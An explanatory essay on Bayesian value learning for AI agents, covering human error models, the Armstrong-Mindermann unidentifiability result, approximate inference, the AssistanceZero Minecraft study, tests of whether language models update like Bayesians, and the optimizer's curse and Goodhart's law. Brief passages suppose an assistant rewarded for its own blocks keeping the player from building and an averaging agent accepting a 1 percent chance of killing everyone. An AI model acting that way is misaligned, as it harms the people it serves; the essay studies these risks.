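| Hypothesis | Before | After one "no" | After a second "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan unwanted, speaker reliable | 0.25 | 0.475 | 0.642 |
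| Plan unwanted, speaker confused | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.178 |
| Plan wanted, speaker reliable | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| Plan wanted, speaker confused | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.178 |

The arithmetic is the same as for the river vote. The probability that the plan is unwanted is the sum of the two "unwanted" rows. It rises from 0.5 to 0.725 after one "no" and to about 0.82 after a second. An agent that assumed she was reliable would have reached 0.95 and then 0.997.

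The agent also learns how reliable the speaker is. After two matching answers, the probability that she is reliable rises from 0.5 to 0.64, because a confused person would be as likely to change her answer as to repeat it. This assumes that the answers are independent. If a confused speaker always repeats her first answer, the second "no" raises the probability that the plan is unwanted only to 0.74.

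For the agent's error models, Dearnaley suggests starting with the assumption that people make mistakes about their values about as often as they do on logic puzzles of similar length in the same circumstances. The agent can check answers to the puzzles, so it can measure how much worse people do when they are drunk or asked a leading question. He notes that this wouldn't cover people who lie for gain. The assumption is a sensible starting point, but the agent can't test it, because nobody has a set of correct answers about values to compare with the ones people give.

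### Why behavior alone cannot separate values from errors

In the example above, more answers would eventually have settled the matter. After ten consecutive "no"s, the agent would be 99.8 percent sure that the plan was unwanted. But suppose the agent also considers a contrary speaker, who says the opposite of what she wants 95 percent of the time. A reliable speaker who doesn't want the plan and a contrary speaker who does are equally likely to give any particular series of answers. If all six combinations start out equally likely, the probability that the plan is unwanted stays at 0.5 no matter how many answers the agent gets. If the agent instead considers contrary speakers a tenth as likely as reliable ones, a long run of "no"s will raise that probability to at most 0.91, a limit set entirely by the prior.

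*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. Even an AI agent that could predict what she would do in any situation could not tell what she wants from her behavior alone. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward into that behavior, because one can always define a planner that produces the behavior no matter what the person wants.

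This ambiguity is worse than the other kinds in inverse reinforcement learning. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, doesn't change which actions are best. When a person acts optimally and several rewards explain what she does, the agent can tell many of them apart by observing her in different surroundings. But if her planner is unknown, observing her in more situations may not help. The potential loss is also large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the agent does, some reward function it can't rule out would make its loss at least half the largest possible.

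The paper's more surprising result is that having the agent prefer simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Scientists often face this kind of problem, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and they choose a simple one. The same approach seems natural for the agent because "she wants the opposite of everything she pursues" sounds contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that explain a person's behavior are enough to generate that behavior, since one only has to run the planner on the reward. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behavior itself. But three absurd explanations are hardly more complex than the behavior, because a few extra lines of code will build them from it:

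- She wants nothing at all, and her planner just produces the behavior.
- She wants only to do exactly what she does in each situation, and is perfectly rational.
- She wants only to avoid doing what she does, and is perfectly irrational.

All three are therefore close to the simplest explanations available. The sensible explanation, in which she has recognizable wants and human biases, also has to specify how large each bias is and when it appears. In one experiment the paper describes, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, but they do not prove it.

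Their argument about the sign needs no such conjecture. If we reverse both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation, however complex it is, we get a person who wants the opposite of everything she seems to want and fails every time to get it. This reversed explanation predicts the same behavior, and its program is only slightly longer. So we can't use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

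Asking her doesn't get around the theorem, because answers are also behavior, and a planner can produce those too. Greater intelligence doesn't get around it either. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Value Learning* recommends the approach as an unusual alignment technique that gets better as AI becomes more capable. A more capable agent would predict people better and draw better conclusions from whatever assumptions it had about human error. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the agent's predictions are perfect, so at least one assumption has to come from somewhere else.

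### What can fill the gap

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think this makes the problem hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they are partly about what counts as reasonable behavior, and hope that a small set would let the agent infer the rest from data. For example, designers might assume that people are rarely contrary, or that somebody who later regrets a choice probably made a mistake.

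This reply is right, but in practice the assumptions would have to come from people, who disagree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and others in which people's answers about their own values depended on the order of the questions. Human writing contains many passages in which people call one another foolish, addicted or sensible, and a language model trained on it could probably imitate those judgments well. The theorem doesn't rule that out. But somebody still has to decide whether the agent should treat the judgments as a guide to what people want or as more behavior to explain.

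Another reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results only for languages they call reasonable, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. They concede that one could design a language in which the true explanation of a person is a single character. Dearnaley more modestly suggests choosing a language well suited to listing the situations in which people make mistakes. Either choice would change which explanation is simplest. However, a designer who picks a language because it makes the right account of human error short is still making a normative assumption, though a less visible one.

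Dearnaley also has a rule for worldviews that no possible observation could tell apart. The agent should count them once if they agree about what people value. If they disagree, it should keep only one, chosen by some principle such as simplicity or how much weight each worldview gives to human corrections. The reversed person is a case of such disagreement. Simplicity won't decide it, for the reasons above. Favoring the worldview that gives more weight to corrections might, provided the designers first define what that means, since an agent with the reversed worldview would also respond to every correction, by concluding the opposite.

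More recently, De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, proposed using the connections among people's values to infer values they have never shown. People care about far more than they ever show. For example, he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, feels the same, because a scorpion threatens health and other things that nearly everyone values. An agent that invents new technologies needs this kind of inference constantly, because nobody has yet shown any attitude toward its inventions.

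On de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of an outcome is its worth for its own sake plus the value it adds by changing the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 20 percent to 8 percent, and having the flu is worth −50 to her. The vaccination is then worth 0.12 × 50 = 6 to her, even though she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake. The example is de Font-Reaulx's, but the numbers are invented. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learner that saw her get the injection might conclude that she enjoys being vaccinated, and learn nothing about her attitude to flu. De Font-Reaulx attributes this to representing values as a plain utility function, which can record that she values both vaccination and avoiding flu, but not that she values vaccination because it helps her avoid flu.

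This is an advance for an agent that can do science. If the river agent knows that residents rejected the dam because it would flood a cemetery, it can predict what they will think of a canal that nobody has proposed yet. But this doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because the inference from Miriam's injection to her fear of flu assumes that she acts sensibly on her beliefs, which is an assumption about her planner. Reversing the sign of everything she values for its own sake also reverses every value derived from it, and the connections still hold. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what the agent should do when a person's beliefs are false, as with a smoker who would quit if he knew the risks.

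### When the model of people is wrong

Designers must assume something about human error, so they need to know how wrong that assumption can be before it misleads the agent. Misspecification means that none of the hypotheses an agent considers is true, and more evidence doesn't necessarily fix it. Suppose the river town really wants the dam, but the ballot is so badly worded that 60 percent of voters mark the wrong box. The agent assumes that each voter marks the right box 95 percent of the time. From 60 votes against and 40 in favor, it will conclude that the town doesn't want the dam, at odds of about 4 × 10²⁵ to 1. If 1,000 voters split the same way, it would be even more certain of this wrong conclusion.

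Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how far people's behavior can depart from each of the field's usual models, including the exponential rule, before an agent draws wrong conclusions about their rewards. In a 2024 follow-up, they measure the resulting errors and conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large ones. Random slips are less of a worry, since an agent with a sensible α expects them. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that these mistakes mislead an agent that treats them as noise.

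Dearnaley has a fair point here about scientific skill. A competent statistician would see that something was wrong with the river vote, because if voters were 95 percent reliable, the result should have been close to 95 to 5 one way or the other. She would ask voters what they thought they were voting for, and would soon learn about the ballot's misleading wording. But if the wording had misled 95 percent of them, the count would have looked exactly like that of a reliable town that didn't want a dam, so it would have given her no reason to ask.

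## Approximations a real system can run

### Why the exact calculation is out of reach

The sums in the river example were easy because the agent had only two hypotheses and two plans. The number of hypotheses grows very quickly as they become more detailed. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that learn which flights a traveler likes. Each simulated traveler has one of five attitudes to each of four features: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. That gives 624 possible travelers, excluding the one who is indifferent to all four features, and a computer can update 624 probabilities almost instantly. With 20 features, there would be about 95 trillion possible travelers.

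The agent also has to work out the best way to pursue each reward function it is considering, because under the exponential rule from the previous section, the likelihood of an action depends on how well the person could do after taking it. If that takes a second each time, planning for 624 travelers takes about ten minutes, and planning for 95 trillion takes three million years.

The agent must then choose its actions while allowing for what it may learn later. The river agent considered only one vote, but twenty votes could turn out in more than a million ways, and the agent would need a plan for each. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) note in *AssistanceZero* that most researchers regard such decisions as computationally intractable, and that earlier work on assistance games used fewer than 20 possible goals.

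### Working with fewer hypotheses

The simplest approximation is to keep a short list of hypotheses and apply Bayes' rule exactly to the list. The agent has the right odds between any two listed hypotheses, but it can't learn anything that isn't on the list. If residents rejected the dam because of the cemetery, an agent with only the two original hypotheses will grow more confident that they love the river. It could reserve some probability for "none of the above", but then it has to guess how likely each vote would be if all its hypotheses were false.

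Sampling lets the agent explore a much larger set of hypotheses without listing them all. In one common method, the agent starts at any hypothesis, considers a small change, and scores the old and new versions by multiplying prior by likelihood. If the new version scores higher, the agent moves to it. If it scores lower, the agent moves with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. After the rejected dam, the scores were 0.4 for "river stays as it is" and 0.1 for "cheap power". The agent always moves from the second to the first but moves back only a quarter of the time, so in the long run it spends 80 percent of its steps on the first. That matches the exact posterior, and the agent never has to add up the scores of every hypothesis. Ramachandran and Amir explored reward functions this way, and saved effort by starting each new plan from the previous one.

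Sampling tends to miss rare hypotheses that matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that residents consider the valley sacred, and that the agent would then score the dam at −10,000. That possibility alone should lower the dam's average score by 10, but an agent that draws 100 independent samples has a 90 percent chance of never drawing it. The sampler can also get stuck on one good explanation when many bad ones lie between it and another. For example, the sensible account of a person and the reversed one fit her behavior equally well, but no series of small changes leads easily from the first to the second.

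When the evidence consists of text, images or thousands of comparisons, designers usually train a neural network to predict people's judgments. A single network scores each plan but doesn't indicate how far to trust the score. An ensemble is a handful of these networks that start from different random settings or learn from different portions of the data. Their scores should mostly be close for plans like those in the data and will often differ for unfamiliar ones, so a cautious agent has reason to mark the unfamiliar plans down. The spread of scores is only a rough substitute for a posterior, because it reflects variation in training and nobody has weighted the networks by prior and likelihood. If residents judged every plan from flattering drawings, all the networks will overrate plans with flattering drawings, and the spread of their scores will not reveal the error.

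An agent can also avoid averaging by using Thompson sampling. It draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, plans as though that hypothesis were true, updates on what happens, and draws again. This requires only one plan per round. It works well when the agent makes the same sort of choice many times, because it keeps trying anything that might still be best. It therefore suits repeated choices, such as recommending restaurants, better than one-off choices, such as whether to build a dam. After the vote, the river agent would still draw "cheap power" a fifth of the time and build the dam. Its expected score would be about 2.5, compared with 3 for always building the weir. It would also see no reason to hold a vote, since it plans as though it already knows the answer.

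The remaining option is to do most of the computation before the agent meets anybody. Designers simulate many people with known preferences and train a neural network to predict those preferences, or the people's next choices, from their earlier behavior. As *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains, a Bayesian predictor adapts faster on average than any other to tasks drawn from the training mix, so training pushes the network toward behaving like one. The mix of simulated people acts as the prior. After training, each estimate takes only one run of the network. But the estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate for people unlike the simulated ones, and the network may not contain an explicit list of probabilities to check.

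### Helping to build an unknown house

Laidlaw and colleagues combined a network of this kind with planning in a game based on Minecraft. A player sees the blueprint of a house and builds it on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid. An AI assistant works on the same grid without seeing the blueprint, which could show any of over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. The pair gains a point for every correct change to a block and loses one for every wrong change.

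The assistant's network outputs suggested actions, an estimate of future points, a forecast of the player's next move, and probabilities for the type of block in each cell of the finished house. A search procedure uses these outputs to try out sequences of moves in advance. Each point depends on a single cell, so probabilities for 1,100 cells are enough to average over the possible houses without listing them. But these probabilities don't show which cells go together. If the house is equally likely to be all stone or all wood, each cell has a 50% chance of being stone and a 50% chance of being wood. The network has to make up for this missing information by predicting again after each move.

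Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't predict the goal separately. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. They then tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, though they warn that this could be dangerous because it may give the assistant a reason to keep the player from building. Even the best version of PPO built only 7 percent of the house. On houses it had never seen in training, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and reduced the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well with the search switched off after training, so the network had already gained the benefit of planning during training.

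The model of the player also mattered. Simulated players that chose nearly optimal actions, roughly as the exponential rule assumes, predicted real people's actions poorly. One of them finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 percent. The most useful simulated players imitated recordings of five people and added some planning. Real players rated an assistant trained with one of these 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Players were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant trained with the simulated player would remove others like them.

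So an agent can make useful plans while uncertain which of an enormous number of possible goals is the right one, provided those goals share a lot of structure. This is hard to extend to human values because training relied on knowing the true goal. The program could compare the network's guesses with the actual blueprint, but nobody has a complete specification of what people value. Designers could make up a large collection of plausible values instead, but the agent would then start with their guesses as its prior.

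### What a guessed prior costs

Bayes' rule has a form that shows how long a bad guess lasts:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

With the earlier likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, each independent rejection of the dam multiplies the odds for the river hypothesis by 4. An agent that started with odds of a million to one against that hypothesis would reach about even odds after ten rejections. But evidence can't raise the probability of a true hypothesis that the agent started at zero, or distinguish two hypotheses that predict the same evidence, as with the reversed person.

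A bad prior can also keep an agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. For the river agent that began with a probability of only 0.1 that residents want the river as it is, one rejection would raise that probability to 0.31. The dam's average score would then be 6.3, still well above the weir's 3. Since a single vote can't change the agent's plan, the agent has no reason to hold one, and its bad guess goes untested. The agent that began at 0.5 gained 1.3 points from the same vote.

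An agent that does science will often have little evidence about its own inventions. Its beliefs about dams may have settled years ago, while its beliefs about how residents would feel about an engineered fish still come mostly from the prior. If it gets only one, irreversible decision about the fish, it doesn't help much that evidence would eventually have outweighed the prior.

### Teaching language models to update

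The flight task lets researchers compare a language model with exact Bayesian inference. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the simulated traveler chose. After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. Their Bayesian Assistant starts by treating all 624 possible travelers as equally likely and updates exactly.

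| Assistant | Percent correct after round 1 | Percent correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, off the shelf | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's answers | 57 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B, off the shelf | 45 | 58 |
| People, on 48 of the travelers | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

Llama 3 70B did best of the eight off-the-shelf models, and most of the others barely improved after the first round. Running 30 rounds or prompting the models to reason step by step didn't help much. But the models included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

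Surprisingly, training on the Bayesian Assistant's answers, which are often wrong in early rounds, worked better than training on correct answers. Qiu and colleagues had suspected that educated guesses would teach a model to stay uncertain. This makes sense, because an assistant that is always right in round one must already know the traveler's preferences, and a model that imitates it learns to commit on too little evidence. The training also improved performance on tasks the models had not practiced. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to 66 percent at recommending hotels and from 54 to 73 percent at web shopping with real products.

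Qiu and colleagues then replaced the simulated travelers with 500 people. The off-the-shelf models did well from the start but never improved. Apparently their priors already matched common preferences, such as for cheap flights, so they could do well without learning. The Bayesian Assistant did worse than with simulated travelers, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had stated, and its exact inference assumed they would. The models trained on its answers only roughly approximated that inference, but they outperformed it.

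A model might give Bayesian answers without anything like beliefs inside it. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in the same trained models. The Gemma model that had learned from the Bayesian Assistant matched the Assistant's choices 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the one that had learned from correct answers. The researchers could partly recover each model's probabilities for the traveler's preferences by fitting simple formulas to its internal activity.

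Tsvilodub and colleagues also inserted different beliefs, for example that the traveler strongly dislikes high prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when Bayes' rule implied it should. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77 on this test, and the other scored 0.52, close to chance, so the Bayesian-trained model does use its beliefs to some extent. But the researchers had to alter its activity across many words and eight layers at once to see the effect, and they do not claim that it is a genuine Bayesian decision maker.

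### Do language models already update this way?

Most language models are never taught by a Bayesian assistant, but they may have learned something similar from ordinary text. A model can often do a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, which researchers call in-context learning. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that this is Bayesian updating. A document usually sticks to one subject, so a model that predicts words well has to infer the subject from what it has read so far. It can infer what a set of examples has in common in the same way. The paper's mathematics concerned an idealized predictor and artificial documents, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that it proves nothing about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

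*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) presents a test of whether a model learns as a Bayesian would. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and predicts heads with a probability of 0.3. It then generates 25 more flips from its own predictions and predicts again. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so although any single run may shift the prediction, the average over many runs should stay at 0.3. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and every Bayesian learner has it when the order of the data doesn't matter.

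Falck and colleagues tested whether in-context learning is Bayesian in models including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On coin flips, the models mostly passed when they generated 25 flips and failed more often when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They are right about exact inference, but, as they acknowledge, long runs are a demanding test of approximate inference. A model with a 1 percent chance of error on each flip has a 22 percent chance of making at least one error in 25 flips and a 63 percent chance in 100.

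Researchers have since disagreed about how serious the failures are. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule on biased coins, and that most of their errors come from bad priors. A model that starts out overrating heads can update perfectly and still give wrong answers. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more coherently. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the martingale tests and claims that a model's predictions can be stabilized enough to resemble a coherent posterior.

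However, other recent studies found that models often depart from Bayes' rule. *BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time. A Bayesian who initially considers every bias equally likely and then sees three heads in four flips predicts heads with a probability of 4/6, or 0.67. The models usually moved in the right direction, but small ones stayed too close to 0.5, and large ones frequently became far too confident. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on a wider range of problems and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context.

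These results conflict less than they seem to, because a larger model can be more consistent from one belief to the next and still be overconfident about a coin. Bad priors can't explain the failures on Falck and colleagues' coin test, which barely depends on the prior because any reasonable Bayesian should pass it.

### Predicting well and knowing how unsure to be

Two agents that make the same prediction can differ in how much they would learn from a survey. Suppose each predicts a 50 percent chance that the next resident will approve of the weir, but one has counted 10,000 ballots, half of them in favor, and the other has seen none. If the next ten residents all approve, the first agent should move to 50.05 percent and the second to about 92 percent, assuming both started with a uniform prior.

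Falck and colleagues make the same point formally. A single prediction mixes uncertainty that more data would remove with uncertainty that no amount of data would remove. To separate them, one can have the model generate many long runs of simulated data and measure how far apart its predictions end up. This only works if the model has the martingale property, which means that its average prediction doesn't drift as it generates data. If the average does drift, the spread no longer measures the uncertainty that more data would remove.

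Some trained models can therefore fairly be called approximately Bayesian in narrow prediction tasks, such as recommending flights, where designers know the possible preferences in advance. For general-purpose language models, published tests support the weaker claim that evidence usually moves their predictions in the right direction, but sometimes by the wrong amount. The tests don't show that these models can estimate their own uncertainty, which a value learner must do to decide whether to ask about preferences before it builds something.

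A more promising approach for now may be to leave part of the calculation to an ordinary program. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate a traveler's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then computed a flight recommendation from those ratings. The results were generally better than when the models recommended a flight directly. This resembles Dearnaley's critic, in which a language model supplies estimates and explicit software combines them. However, somebody has to list the possible preferences in advance, which was already difficult for online shopping.

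## Choosing actions when value estimates are uncertain

The obvious rule for choosing a plan is to pick the one with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who keeps following this rule should expect disappointment, even if no single estimate is biased. Dearnaley says that a competent scientist would know about this curse and correct for it. The correction is simpler and requires much less caution than he suggests.

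### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

Suppose the river agent compares ten plans that are all really worth 0. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Any one estimate is right on average, but the agent acts on the highest of the ten, which averages 1.54. With three plans the figure is 0.85, and with 30 it's about 2. An agent that comes up with more plans will therefore tend to overestimate the one it chooses by more.

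*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect is general. The plan the agent picks has an estimate at least as high as the truly best plan's, and a true value no higher. The picked plan's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best plan's estimate exceeds its own. For the best plan that excess averages zero, so for the picked plan it averages zero or more.

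The disappointment is greatest when the ten plans are equally good. If they differ a lot, the agent usually picks the right one and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007) had to correct their simulated figures for this, but the pattern held. The disappointment is also smaller when the plans share errors. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the agent overestimates the plan it picks 75 percent of the time. If the errors always match because both plans rest on the same guess about the price of power, it does so only half the time.

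### What Bayes' rule repairs

In a more realistic case, the plans differ in value. Suppose their true values and the estimation errors are both normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates then have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and the highest of ten averages 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.18. A high estimate might come from a good plan or a lucky error. Since both vary equally, the chosen plan's true value is on average half its estimate, or 1.09.

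Smith and Winkler's remedy is to replace each estimate with its posterior mean, the average true value given that estimate. For normal distributions centered on zero, this is:

posterior mean = estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is that of the errors. With both at 1, the agent halves every estimate. It then expects 1.09 and gets 1.09, so the disappointment is gone. If it has the wrong idea of how much the true values vary, it gets a different answer:

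| What the agent assumes | Value it expects | Value it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Takes estimates at face value | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| True values have standard deviation 2 | 1.74 | 1.09 |
| True values have standard deviation 1 (correct) | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| True values have standard deviation 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.09 |

All four agents choose the same plan because each scales all its estimates by a single factor. But the agent in the second row would turn down a certain 1.5 for a plan worth 1.09. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) makes the same point, that the bias returns when the prior differs from the real distribution.

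The correction can also change which plan ranks highest if some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave a hypothetical example with ten boxes of coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is almost exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 20 coins either way, and the highest of them reads 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so anyone who takes the box labeled 60 gets about five fewer coins than the box labeled 50 holds.

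All this depends on a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where an agent is supposed to get one. Sometimes the estimates themselves can help. An agent that assumes true values have a standard deviation of 2 should see estimates with a variance of about 5, but in the example it would see about 2. With a hundred plans, it would easily notice the difference. James and Stein showed in 1961 that shrinking a group of three or more such estimates toward a common point, by an amount calculated from the estimates, reduces their total squared error. But this requires a group of comparable plans and a fair idea of how noisy the estimates are, and an agent considering the first engineered fish has neither.

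Dearnaley cites both papers as proof that statisticians solved the problem long ago. However, Smith and Winkler solve it by choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean, whereas he treats maximizing the mean as the mistake. In early 2023 he argued that an agent that maximizes the mean would pursue one overestimate after another until it had tried them all. That is true if the agent maximizes raw estimates, or means calculated from a bad prior. With a correct prior, the posterior mean has no such bias, so the agent doesn't need to subtract anything further. It should be more pessimistic than that only if its prior is wrong or it has left out some hypotheses.

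He is right that the statistics is old, but professionals don't seem to have paid it much attention. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, says that its author published an article much like Smith and Winkler's a year after theirs. The post counts three citations of that article, none of them impressive.

### Does Goodhart's law go away too?

Dearnaley applies the same solution to Goodhart's law, and in one comment he limits the claim to "this version" of it. The limit matters, because optimizing a measure can go wrong in several ways. Alignment researchers usually distinguish four:

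- *Regressional*: the measure equals the target plus random error, so the best-scoring plan is probably an overestimate. This is the optimizer's curse.
- *Extremal*: the measure tracks the target in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones. Residents may like the river better the more water it carries, until it floods their houses.
- *Causal*: the measure and the target go together without one causing the other. Towns that love their river may have many anglers, but paying people to fish won't make a town love its river.
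- *Adversarial*: somebody else learns what the agent measures and games it. A contractor might design dams to look good to the agent's software.

*Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* calls the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's curse". Using posterior means directly addresses the regressional case. It could also address the other cases, but only if the agent's hypotheses already included the flood, the irrelevance of the anglers and the contractor's tricks.

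Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, doubts that Bayesian estimates fully solve even the regressional case. He withdrew his earlier claim that they did because it assumes an objectively correct prior. He thinks an agent really needs calibration, meaning that nobody could improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. An agent can learn calibration where it often sees how its estimates turn out, but it can't learn much about the extreme values that it has rarely met and that a strong optimizer seeks out. *AISC team report* (2023) adds that the best actions usually lie far from the designers' data, so an agent that searches for them always relies heavily on its prior.

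He also questions whether uncertainty protects the true values at all. If optimizing one slightly wrong utility function is dangerous, optimizing an average of many slightly wrong functions may be only a little less dangerous. Suppose the agent gives the true utility function a probability of 0.4 and divides the remaining 0.6 among other functions. If a plan scores −10 under the true function and +10 under all the others, its average is +2, and the agent may go ahead. In the worst case, the true function needs a probability above one half to be sure of any influence.

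Demski was disputing Stuart Armstrong's claim to have beaten Goodhart's law. Armstrong replied that Demski's objection assumes people's values are roughly linear in resources. If people lose a great deal when something essential is missing, the score under the true function would be −1,000 instead of −10, and the average would be −394. This is a fair answer when the agent knows that losses are steep. Demski suggests there is also hope because all the plausible functions had to fit the same evidence and so should mostly agree, but he doesn't think this is quite enough.

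### Dearnaley's gamble

Dearnaley's example has two actions, A and B. The agent is almost certain that A is worth +1. It gives B about a 1 percent chance of being lethal, scored at minus one billion, and a 99 percent chance of being marvelous. Dearnaley lists the gain from the marvelous outcome as 10,000,002 and B's average value as about 1.98. But these figures give an average near −100,000, so an agent that maximized the average would not choose B. A gain of 10,101,012 would give B an average of 1.88, close to what he intended.

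The average is very sensitive to the chance of death. If that chance is two billionths above 1 percent, the average drops to −0.14. An error half that size is enough to put B below A. No agent knows a probability this precisely, so Dearnaley concludes that the agent should take A for now and look for a safe way to find out more about B.

This is good advice, but sensitivity alone doesn't justify it. The agent's 1 percent estimate might equally be two billionths too high, in which case B is better than it looks. If errors in both directions are equally likely, they cancel out and the average is still 1.88. The example better shows how valuable the missing information is. An agent that could learn beforehand whether B was lethal would take B 99 percent of the time and A otherwise, for an average of about 10 million. So even an agent that cares only about averages would give up almost that much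 value for a reliable test.

The two approaches choose differently when no test is possible. The averaging agent then takes B for an expected advantage of 0.88, with a 1 percent chance that everybody dies. To refuse B, an agent that accepts these scores needs some reason to think its 1 percent estimate is more likely too low than too high. It might have found B by searching through thousands of gambles for the most attractive one. Such a search favors gambles whose dangers the agent has underestimated, although a correct posterior would already allow for this. Or the agent might suspect that it hasn't thought of every way B could kill people.

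### Odds that nobody knows

Dearnaley's distinction between known and guessed odds goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an illustration by John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, nobody could give the probability that someone would invent it, because describing it well enough to estimate that probability would have meant inventing it. An agent that does original research is in this position fairly often.

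Not everybody accepts the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. He is right in that an agent has to act somehow, and one can usually find probabilities that would justify what it does, but those probabilities may still be poor. Lehman and colleagues point out that Bayesian methods need someone to define the set of hypotheses first. They blame the mortgage crisis of 2007 partly on lenders who assumed that large numbers of risky loans wouldn't default together and optimized on that assumption.

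Some uncertainty about a model is harmless. If the agent knows the physics of a weir and lacks only one number, whose range is narrow, Dearnaley would let it treat its uncertainty about that number as known odds. In other cases, he wants it to judge each plan by a lower confidence bound, a value that the plan will exceed with some high probability. This probability should rise with the number of plans the agent compares. For half a million plans with independent, poorly known values, he suggests 99.9999 percent. For a normal distribution, that means subtracting about 4.75 standard deviations from the mean, so his rule of subtracting five is about right for a search of this size.

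Subtracting five standard deviations is far too strict for a small search. In the example with ten plans, the best has an average posterior mean of 1.09, and the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.71. The subtraction gives −2.45, so the agent would do nothing, although a plan with those figures has only about a 6 percent chance of being worth less than zero. The rule also relies on the agent's own standard deviation. If the agent has overlooked the possibility that its fish will spread a disease, that standard deviation may be small, and the rule would then subtract little.

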